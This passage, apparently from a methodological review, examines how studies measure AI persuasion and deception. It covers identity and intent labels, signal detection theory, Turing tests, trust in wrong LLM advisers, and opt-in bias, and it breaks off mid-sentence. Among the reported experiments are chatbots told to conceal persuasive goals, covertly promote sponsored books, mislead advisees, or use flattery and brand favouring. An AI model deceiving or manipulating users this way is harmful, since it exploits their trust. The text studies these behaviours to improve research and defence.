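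This is a large difference, but Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, leaving about 180. If the 87 had reacted like people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would lower the group's average from 13 points to about 11. If they had not moved at all, the average would be just under 9, not far above the AI label's 7. Ballot and colleagues also note that the people who fell for the deception may have been the most gullible in the debate. Because people were removed based on whether they believed the label, the two groups were no longer purely random.

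Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports the reverse. In experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM argued for whichever side the participant opposed, and the researchers presented it either as an AI or as another participant. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used words such as "but" and "however" less and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

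Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't be persuaded. Participants in pilot studies rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens people's existing opinions because they have to come up with reasons for them. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. It also shrank when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner, and it disappeared when they read a message they couldn't answer.

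The one-way result fits the small differences between labels on written messages, but it does not explain why Boissin and colleagues found no difference in conversation, or why people in Ballot's experiment argued no less with the partner they thought was an AI. The topic may partly explain this. People care less about when to exercise than about whether a government has deceived them about a vaccine. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health topics make people more careful about sources, and that suspicion of chatbots has grown since Boissin's experiment.

 

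A more likely explanation is that identity labels lead people to assume other things about the speaker. Ballot's "human" partners had backstories, such as being journalists learning to discuss complicated topics, which suggest someone practising rather than trying to persuade. Participants rated them as more neutral than the AI. In Tomaino's studies, the AI label led participants to believe that their partner couldn't change its mind. If identity matters mainly because of the purposes and abilities people associate with it, its effect should vary between studies, as it does.

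### Why a guess about the speaker does not show cause

All these experiments randomised what people were told, but in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) only asked people what they believed. They had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or each other in short, timed rounds, then asked whether the opponent had been a human or an AI. About three in four of those who debated GPT-4 answered correctly. People who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with it (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%).

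Good arguments may both persuade people and sound like a machine, so people who believe their opponent is an AI could be persuaded more often even if the belief isn't the cause. Suppose 100 people face strong arguments, which persuade half of them, and 100 face weak ones, which persuade a fifth. If strong arguments also make more people guess "AI", then people who guess "AI" will be persuaded more often on average, even though the guess itself has no effect.

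| | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 40 of 80 persuaded | 10 of 20 persuaded |
| Weak arguments | 8 of 40 persuaded | 12 of 60 persuaded |
| Everyone | 48 of 120 (40%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |

The people who guessed "AI" were persuaded more often, even though the guess made no difference within either row. Being persuaded could also have led people to guess "AI", because Salvi and colleagues asked for the guess after the debate, when people already knew whether they had changed their minds. The researchers say that the result is a correlation and that they can't tell whether the guess or the persuasion came first.

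They do show that these beliefs are unlikely to explain their main result. GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human debater, and adjusting for what people believed about their opponent lowered this only to 70.2%. The original article also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the personal details than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (*p* = .07).

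### Warnings about motives

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their intent group the chatbot's exact goal. A vaguer warning may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall.

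In the second experiment, a third group read the general warning and also learned which answer the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and the specific one by 3.50, which was not a significant difference. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest extra benefit from the specific warning. The general warning also already mentioned motives, which further weakens the test. The comparison suggests that telling people which answer the AI will argue for adds little once they know it may have an agenda, perhaps because its first message makes its position obvious.

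Orchinik and Rand's percentages call for the same caution as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. The AI argued against whatever position a participant started with, and people who give extreme answers at first tend to give milder ones the second time even without being persuaded. Some of the change in the control group was therefore not persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair because participants were randomly assigned.

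A belief that the AI favours the opposing political party has a smaller effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as that a government budget works like a household's. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources friendly to the opposing party. The stronger version of this message also included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced the conversation's corrective effect on the misconception by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86 on a five-step scale from 0 to 4.

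Another group read that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction and that AI companies try to correct them. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this message did. People apparently worry less about a bias that could go either way than about one against them, although the mention of companies correcting the problem may also have reassured them.

Telling people about a chatbot's commercial purpose had much less effect in a shopping test. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep, and secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and put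 a "Sponsored" label on each one, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning and labels.

That result rules out an effect as large as the one in the political experiments, though the labels may still have had a smaller effect. Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Halving the chatbot's influence would have reduced the labelled group's figure to about 41%, which is below its confidence interval of 50.6% to 60.4%.

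Shoppers may not have connected the label with the chatbot's advice. Even those who saw labels and a warning later identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of only 35.1%. Shoppers also had less reason to resist than people facing a political persuader, who wants them to give up something they believe. The chatbot only recommended one unfamiliar novel over another, and a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points, and by as much among those who had seen the labels all along.

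### What people believe about the AI's ability

Beliefs about an AI's ability can change how people approach a task even when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues showed this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). They gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping, though nobody had any help. People who believed they had AI help expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had done better. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is a correlation, and people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

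In a 2023 study, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft and colleagues told some participants that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart. These participants still expected to do well, and a replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Researchers who want participants to think poorly of an AI can't assume that a negative description is enough.

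These experiments measured performance on small tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about persuasion, but they give a reason to look closely at labels that mention expertise. The labels on policy messages compared an *expert* AI with a policy *expert*, which kept apparent ability roughly equal, but Boissin and colleagues' "expert" may have seemed more authoritative as well as more human. Orchinik and Rand warned people about both ability and purpose, telling them that LLMs make honest mistakes and may have motives. Some of the warning's effect could therefore come from people thinking the AI was less reliable.

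### Raters may react to labels that targets ignore

A source label can change how people score a message even when it has little effect on how far the message persuades them. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each rater either saw no description of the author or saw the same one throughout: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance.

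Raters scored the fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of 5 when they thought a human had written them, alone or with AI assistance, and between 2.4 and 2.6 with the other labels or none. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Raters who thought a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

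A difference of nearly one point on a five-point scale is large, and it came from identity alone. If a team compared human and AI messages by asking raters to score them with the authors named, it could find a clear human advantage in weak arguments that would not show up in targets' opinions. The labels were unusually prominent, and the raters had just had a short introduction to fallacies, so casual readers might react less. The result is still a good reason to hide authorship from raters, even if labels seem harmless for targets.

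### Why would purpose matter more than identity?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their label failed because it gave people no new information. This is surely right about their experiment, where 98% of the control group already knew what the label disclosed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the labels on policy messages did give people new information and still made little difference. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument doesn't help people much in judging whether the argument is good or whose interests it serves.

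Even the control group had clues to the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people in the control group tended to agree afterwards that their partner had been trying to persuade them, scoring about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The disclosure raised this score by only about 0.6 points, yet it removed half of the shift in opinion. This may be a matter of timing, since people who know beforehand that the chat is a sales pitch can look for flaws from the first message, while those who work it out halfway through have already taken in several arguments.

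The transcripts support this. In the intent group, 15.5% of people wrote an explicit disagreement such as "I'm not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. DiGiuseppe and Robison also compared transcripts and found that people who read the stronger party warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they simply dismissed the AI. Tomaino's account similarly links less arguing to more persuasion. Still, none of these warning experiments randomised the arguing itself, so it could be a by-product of resistance rather than its cause.

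The disclosure may instead have worked because it was alarming. It had a highlighted box, the word "Important" and a quoted order to keep the goal from the user. Learning that a speaker has orders to hide something might put people off regardless of the speaker's purpose. Orchinik and Rand's milder warning achieved a similar reduction without revealing any secret order, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on revealing concealment, though their warning did mention manipulation.

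Demand effects could also contribute. Participants who read that a chatbot has instructions to change their opinion may infer that the study tests whether they can resist, and may not want to seem easily swayed. That would lower their final answers even if the arguments were just as convincing. The result rules out simple compliance with the chatbot's goal, which would have moved answers the other way. Participants also disagreed more during the chat, before they reached the final questions, which makes it less likely that they merely misreported their opinions at the end.

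Researchers could separate these explanations by disclosing the chatbot's intent to everyone in the same words, then telling some people that they expect most participants to resist the chatbot and others that they expect most to change their minds anyway. If the two groups' final answers barely differed, the disclosure would mostly be changing what people think of the speaker. A third group could learn the chatbot's purpose only after the conversation, just before the final questions. This group would know as much about the purpose as the others when they answered, but could not have used that knowledge to argue with the chatbot.

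## How warnings and expected lie rates shift deception judgments

Asking detectors to judge whether an AI is lying acts as a warning, whereas targets can go through a whole study without wondering whether it is honest. The question makes detectors more suspicious, just as disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose made targets resist it. Suspicious people catch more lies even if they are no better at telling lies from truth, but they also accuse more honest speakers.

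How often an AI fools people in a deception test depends partly on the AI's skill and partly on how suspicious the judges are, so this figure alone doesn't measure the AI's skill.

### Why people believe most of what they hear

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 reports on how well people detect lies without training or special equipment. On average people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so if half the statements were true, people believed 57% of all the statements.

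*Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Deception researcher Timothy Levine measures it as the share of messages that people judge honest, and has always found a share above one half. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the messages are actually honest. Believing 57% of statements is too trusting when half are lies and the judge can barely tell which, but far too suspicious when 90% are true.

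Levine's *truth-default theory* explains the bias by proposing that people usually presume a speaker is honest without considering whether they are lying. This works well because most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. People start to consider deception only when something triggers suspicion. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) gives hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as examples of triggers. An experimenter's instructions can easily be such a warning.

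A warning makes people think about lying but doesn't necessarily make them expect it, so they may still be too trusting. Levine treats whether people consider deception as separate from how trusting they are. According to *When to believe lies*, an IAI essay on his theory, people still believe more often than they doubt even when researchers forewarn them of possible deceit and ask them to judge each message.

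Clare and Levine (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom assess a message's honesty unless someone prompts them to. This makes it hard to measure how well an AI deceives ordinary users. Asking "Was it lying?" after a conversation creates some of the suspicion that people then report, but researchers who never ask may miss doubts that people had and didn't mention. Researchers can partly address this by first asking for general impressions, counting how many people bring up dishonesty, and only then asking about it directly.

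Street argues that people judging whether someone is lying adapt to the context rather than fall back on a default, because the statements themselves give them so little to go on. On this view, someone who believes nearly everything may be relying on the fact that most statements are true. A warning would then tell people how common lies are, rather than trigger a new way of thinking. For most AI tests, both accounts predict that people who expect more lies will report more lies.

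### How to separate skill from suspicion

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate a judge's ability to detect lies from the judge's suspicion. The theory was first used for problems such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen, and it treats a lie as a faint signal.

Suppose each statement gives the judge an impression of dishonesty that can be expressed as a number. The numbers for truths form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The numbers for lies form the same curve shifted to the right, because lies seem slightly more dishonest on average. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the judge's *sensitivity*, written d′ (pronounced "d prime"). When d′ is 0, the curves are identical and the judge can only guess, and when d′ is 3, they hardly overlap.

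The judge also needs a rule for turning impressions into answers. The *response threshold*, *k*, is the impression of dishonesty above which the judge answers "lie". Two rates follow:

*H = 1 − Φ(k − d′)*

*F = 1 − Φ(k)*

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of lies that the judge catches, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies. Φ(*x*) is the proportion of the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*.

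For a hypothetical judge with a d′ of 1, truths centre on 0 and lies on 1. Before any warning, this judge is fairly trusting, with a threshold of 1.25. That is 0.25 above the centre of the lies, and 40% of a bell curve falls beyond that point, so the judge catches 40% of the lies. The threshold is 1.25 above the centre of the truths, so the judge mistakes 11% of them for lies. The researchers then warn the judge that the AI may be lying, and the threshold drops to 0.25.

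| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 | 1 |
| Response threshold | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Lies that the judge catches | 40.1% | 77.3% |
| Truths that the judge calls lies | 10.6% | 40.1% |
| Lies that get past the judge | 59.9% | 22.7% |

The AI's deception rate in the last row falls from 60% to 23% because the judge has become readier to say "lie". Neither the AI's skill nor the judge's has changed, and the judge now also calls four in ten honest statements lies. Readers of a report that gave only the last row might conclude that the warning had taught people to see through the AI, or that the second test had used a more honest or less capable model.

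Researchers can reverse the calculation to recover d′ from the two rates. Writing *z* for the function that turns a proportion back into a position on the bell curve,

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

For the judge, this is −0.25 − (−1.25) = 1 before the warning and 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1 after it. The calculation requires *F*, so a study in which the AI always lies can't measure sensitivity.

A d′ of 1 is higher than people usually achieve when detecting lies. In Bond and DePaulo's averages, people judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. At that level the two curves almost coincide, so nearly any change in how often people judge lies to be lies will come with a similar change for truths. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that people do so badly partly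 because most signs of lying are weak. But they also cite a meta-analysis in which machine-learning classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy on written statements. With equal numbers of truths and lies and a neutral threshold, that would be a d′ of about 1.3, so written statements seem to contain more evidence than people use.

### The share of lies changes the score

Many studies report accuracy, the percentage of judgments that are correct. Accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies, even if the judge treats every statement in exactly the same way. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this in a simple model. With *p* as the share of statements that are lies,

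*accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)*

The first part counts the lies that the judge catches and the second counts the truths that the judge believes. Applied to the judge in the example, it gives these results:

| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy before the warning | Accuracy after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| One tenth | 84.5% | 61.6% |

The same warning makes this judge slightly more accurate when half the statements are lies and much less accurate when a tenth are. It has no effect on accuracy when about 44% are lies. Laboratory studies often use equal numbers of truths and lies because this is statistically efficient, but people would soon stop using an assistant that lied in half its answers. A warning that looks useful in the laboratory could therefore do harm outside it, at least if a false accusation is as bad as a missed lie.

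A judge can also be highly accurate without being skilled at detecting lies. When a tenth of the statements are lies, someone who believes every statement is right 90% of the time, which is more accurate than the judge in the example was before or after the warning.

The model treats the judge's threshold as fixed, whereas people who know how common lies are can adjust to it. With equally costly mistakes, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

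*k\* = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a d′ of 1 the best threshold is 0.5 when half the statements are lies and about 2.7 when a tenth are. At 2.7 the judge catches fewer than 5% of lies and is right 90.1% of the time, hardly better than someone who believes everything. When lies are rare and hard to spot, near-total trust is the most accurate policy.

The lie rate affects results in two ways. The real rate changes accuracy arithmetically, even if judges behave the same way. The rate that judges *expect* changes their threshold for doubting a statement, and so changes the shares of lies and truths they doubt. Researchers usually choose and report the real rate, but they less often control the expected one. A judge told that "some" of an AI's answers are false might imagine one in twenty or one in two.

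The consequences of each kind of mistake also matter. If calling an honest speaker a liar is embarrassing, people will want stronger evidence before doing it. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of them deceptive, along with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict was, the further people's own judgments departed from it, especially when the verdict was that the account was a lie. Some of this is probably an artefact of the rating scale, since anyone who prefers moderate answers will end up further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But that wouldn't explain why people resisted verdicts of lying more than verdicts of honesty. Loconte and colleagues suggest that this is partly because calling someone a liar has social consequences. People may be less reluctant to call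 a chatbot a liar, in which case their thresholds for humans and machines would differ even with identical statements.

### Do warnings ever improve detection?

A warning could in principle raise sensitivity by making people read more carefully. Most of the research on this concerns misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, online games that teach people about misinformation by having them produce it. They separated sensitivity from response threshold and found that players became more likely to call news items false, including true ones, but no better at telling true items from false ones. Earlier analyses had credited the games with helping people spot fake news.

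However, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that training of this general kind improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. These are different skills, because a claim's emotional tone does not show whether it is true.

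These results fit together if sensitivity improves only when people gain something that helps them tell lies from truths. A lesson on the tricks of fake news helps if fake items use those tricks more than real ones do. The sort of warning usually given in AI tests, "This AI may be lying", doesn't help people decide which statements are lies, so it should mostly shift their threshold for calling a statement a lie. But even a bare warning can do more than shift the threshold. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that repetition increased people's belief in statements less when they expected to encounter falsehoods. The warning seems to have made people rely less on a misleading feeling of familiarity. If an AI repeats its false claims more than its true ones, a warning like this could improve detection.

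Practice may also help people tell AIs from humans. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, people who had played more rounds of an AI-spotting game were more accurate with both machine and human partners. Growing suspicion alone would have raised accuracy with machines and lowered it with humans, so these players seem to have been better at telling the two apart. But people chose how many rounds to play, so those who were already good at it may have played more.

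### What judges expect in a Turing test

Detecting a machine that poses as a human is the same kind of problem as detecting a lie. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange written messages with a human and a computer and try to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of these tests on LLMs and changed what interrogators knew about the odds of meeting a machine.

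Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public website where people chatted for up to five minutes with one partner and then judged whether it was a human or an AI. Often no other humans were online, so some players met one AI after another. Nobody had told these players what share of partners were machines, but user feedback suggested that experience led them to assume their partner was a machine before the chat started. Jones and Bergen dropped the 2,104 games, almost a third of the total, in which an interrogator's last three partners had all been AIs.

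Even after this, only 793 of the remaining 4,730 games (17%) had a human partner. Interrogators judged the human partners to be human 66% of the time, GPT-4 with its best prompt 49.7% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator played only once, which prevented suspicion from building up over several games. The researchers assigned interrogators equally to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA and a human, so the chance of an AI was three in four. They didn't tell interrogators these odds, only that their partner would be either a human or an AI, which most people would probably read as even odds. Interrogators were right in about 60% of games overall, while someone who knew the real odds could have been right in 75% by always answering "AI".

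Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, which was not significantly different from 50%, and Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed. But interrogators judged real humans to be human in 67% of games, significantly more often than GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, despite the paper's title, "People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test". They correctly identified GPT-4 in 46% of games and mistook humans for AI in 33%, which gives a d′ of 0.34. This is poor, but better than the 0.2 people achieve with ordinary lies.

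Whether GPT-4 reaches 50% also depends on the interrogators' threshold for judging a partner human. If they had kept the same sensitivity but doubted half the humans, GPT-4 would have passed in 37% of games. If they had believed 80% of the humans, it would have passed in 69%. A line in the instructions about how many partners were machines might have been enough to change whether GPT-4 reached 50%.

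Jones and Bergen included ELIZA because a high pass rate for GPT-4 could just mean that interrogators were credulous. ELIZA's 22% pass rate shows that they weren't entirely credulous. It is also the most useful figure for comparing the tests, because ELIZA has hardly changed in sixty years.

#### Telling judges that exactly one is human

A different design removes most of the problem. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted with a human and an AI at the same time and then chose which was the human. The interrogators knew that there was one of each, as Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The real and expected odds were therefore both even, and a suspicious interrogator couldn't call everyone a machine.

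With a choice between two partners, the interrogator only has to compare impressions, so the response threshold drops out. The chance of choosing correctly is

*Φ(d′/√2)*

which is 76% for a judge with a d′ of 1, however trusting or suspicious that judge is. Reversing the formula makes it possible to compare this test roughly with the earlier ones.

| Test | Machines as a share of partners | ELIZA: taken for human | d′ for ELIZA | Best LLM: taken for human | d′ for best LLM |
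|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public website, one partner | 83% | 22% | 1.2 | GPT-4, 50% | 0.4 |
| Paid participants, one partner | 75% | 22% | 1.2 | GPT-4, 54% | 0.3 |
| Two partners at once | 50% | 23% | 1.0 | GPT-4.5, 73% | −0.9 |

People's ability to recognise ELIZA hardly changed between tests with different participants, odds and instructions, which suggests that d′ measures something stable. The last figure is negative because interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. If they hadn't been able to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it half the time. They noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, presumably because GPT-4.5 matched their expectations of a human better than the humans did. It had also been instructed to adopt a human-like persona, and without those instructions it was chosen in only 36% of games.

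This design is now the standard test of whether an AI can pass as human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three AI systems reached 50% in it. The design can't measure how often people would be fooled in ordinary life, where nobody tells them that one of two strangers is a machine. Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their results were likely a lower bound on deception elsewhere, because people who aren't looking for machines will miss more of them. This is plausible, since nearly all of Bai and colleagues' unwarned readers took GPT's messages for human writing. But such people would miss more machines because they need more evidence before suspecting one, so they would also mistake fewer humans for machines.

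In a newer version of the test, judges try to identify a particular person instead of any human. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to imitate one member of the team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the person and the AI at the same time, then had to choose which was real. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, a range that includes both chance and fairly good detection.

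In another ten rounds, the two partners were the AI and a friend who was also imitating the team member. Interrogators chose the AI in seven, which is again too few to rule out chance. Because both partners were impostors, choosing one doesn't show that the interrogator was convinced. Someone who found both imitations unconvincing still had to pick the better one. Forced choices are useful for comparing two speakers, but they don't show how suspicious people are of both.

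### Advisers who are repeatedly wrong

Detectors usually judge an AI after one conversation, but people use the same assistant for months and could learn from its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM adviser and answered those five again. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and always disagreed with the participant in the fifth.

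All participants received a mild warning. The consent form mentioned that the study involved some deception, and the instructions said that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told participants to think critically. The warning didn't make them cautious. In an experiment where participants never learned the right answers, 89% switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation when the adviser had been wrong in the previous four, compared with 90% when it had been right in all four.

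Learning the right answer after each conversation strongly affected whether the adviser could persuade participants. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to get this feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. Among participants with feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. Telling participants that the adviser might be wrong had little effect compared with letting them see that it had been wrong.

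The first experiment suggests that feedback changed people's threshold for accepting advice without making them better at recognising false advice. The adviser's last answer was true for about half the participants and false for the rest, and all of these participants had received feedback. A bad record made them accept fewer answers, but they accepted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, so they showed no sign of being able to tell them apart. These were the questions that participants had felt least sure about, however, so they had little knowledge with which to check the advice.

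On questions where people were confident, they did better. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared LLM advisers with human ones. If accepting an answer counts as judging it true, sensitivity can be estimated here too:

| Adviser | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |
| LLM | 78% | 63% | 0.4 |

People accepted nearly twice as many false answers from the LLM as from humans, partly because they accepted more of the LLM's answers overall, true and false. They may also have been worse at telling its true answers from its false ones, but that difference was not significant. Looking only at the false answers would lead someone to attribute all of the LLM's advantage to skill at deception.

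Participants couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had seen it fail four times gave an average rating of 5.7 for how likely it was to have made honest mistakes, and 5.9 for how likely it was to have been instructed to mislead them. The adviser did have such instructions, and could have answered correctly without them. Tests that ask people whether an AI was "deceptive" need to account for this, because people may say yes about an AI that is merely bad at physics.

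### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' second experiment rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), yet followed it just as much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, by contrast, found that people resisted an AI's influence without reporting that they had noticed it.

In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used five manipulative tactics at ten set points. It flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics the user hadn't raised and gave harmful advice. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative. Some worked without help, and some read a briefing on the tactics beforehand. For others, a second AI monitored the conversation, and when it detected a tactic, an animated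 dog barked and displayed a prompt to think again. Half of this group could dismiss the prompt, and the other half had to write a reply before continuing.

80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and no kind of help significantly increased flagging. But the dismissable prompts reduced how often people followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, from 71.7% to 53.7%. For example, when the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than its neighbour, half the unaided group chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissable prompts. Among people who had to write a reply, the rate at which they followed manipulative suggestions was 63.0%, which was not a significant reduction.

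The warnings appeared to work when measured by participants' choices, but not when measured by how often they flagged manipulation. To flag a message, people must notice the manipulation, remember the button and think it worth interrupting their task. Those with the dog may also have seen no point in flagging a message it had already barked at. An absence of flags therefore doesn't show that people were unaware of the manipulation, although participants' ratings afterwards of how much manipulation there had been didn't differ between groups either.

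The experiment can't show whether the warnings improved people's judgment or just made them less compliant. The flagging rate covers only messages the researchers scripted to be manipulative, so it is a hit rate without a false alarm rate. The compliance rate also covers only manipulative suggestions. If people with the dog also turned down more of the chatbot's honest suggestions, the fall of 18 percentage points would partly reflect general distrust. This could have happened, because the dog barked at about four of the 18 ordinary messages in each session, as well as at nearly nine of the ten manipulative ones. The chatbot also offered choices during ordinary messages, and comparing compliance there would help show whether people had become more distrustful in general.

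### What a deception test has to report

Readers can interpret a deception rate only if they also know how often the same judges doubt honest statements. Ideally, the honest statements come from the same AI and match the deceptive ones in topic and style, since judges might otherwise be detecting a difference in subject or tone. The equivalent in a Turing test is how often judges mistake real humans for machines. Readers can calculate d′ and the judges' threshold from the two rates.

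Researchers also need to state the real share of lies or machines, what they told judges about it, and preferably what judges believed it to be. They can ask about that belief at the end so the question doesn't affect the verdicts. They should also report the exact wording and timing of the question about lying, any payment for correct answers, and any feedback between judgments. Thresholds may differ between students and paid online participants, so a comparison of two AI systems should draw both groups of judges from the same pool.

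If judges rate their confidence instead of only answering yes or no, researchers can calculate hits and false alarms as if judges had answered "lie" only when certain, when at least fairly sure, and so on. If one AI is harder to detect at every level of confidence, the difference isn't due to where judges set their threshold for calling something a lie. Having each judge assess several statements also helps, because pooling single judgments from people with different thresholds tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is. However, repeated judgments give people more chances to learn how common the lies are.

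Studies of manipulation should also compare responses to honest and manipulative suggestions, recording what people notice separately from what they do. A warning that reduces compliance with bad advice from 72% to 54% is valuable if people still follow good advice as often as before. If compliance with good advice also falls by 18 points, the warning has only made people less willing to follow advice in general.

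## Who takes part and who drops out

The same AI, with the same instructions and questions, can get different results from different people. A person's answers count only if they see the advert, agree to take part, pass the screening and finish the study. *Opt-in bias* is the distortion caused by differences between people who agree to take part, or who stay to the end, and those who do not.

Random assignment usually comes after the first three filters, so it can't make participants similar to people who never joined. It does make the groups in a study similar to each other, which lets researchers attribute a difference between them to the AI.

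### What each filter can do

The table lists some plausible ways each filter could distort a result. The persuasion result is how far the AI moves opinion, and the deception result is how often it fools the human judges.

| Filter | Persuasion result | Deception result | Does random assignment keep the groups comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the advert | Too high if the advert mostly reaches people who trust AI, too low if it mostly reaches people with firm political views | Too low if it mostly reaches people who know AI writing well | Yes |
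| Agreeing | Too high if people who are open to AI accept more often | Too low if the study attracts people who enjoy catching machines out | Yes |
| Passing screening | Too low if the rules exclude vulnerable people, too high if they exclude people who would ignore the arguments | Too low if the rules keep only careful readers | Yes, if screening comes before assignment |
| Finishing | Too high if people who resist the AI leave | Too high if suspicious people leave | Only if similar people leave each group |

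Even where the answer in the last column is yes, the size of the effect may be wrong for the public. Suppose an AI would shift willing people by 10 points and unwilling people by 2, and 30% of the population is willing to take part. Everyone in the treatment and control groups is then willing, and the study correctly finds that the AI shifts such people by 10 points. If the whole population had the same conversation, the average shift would be

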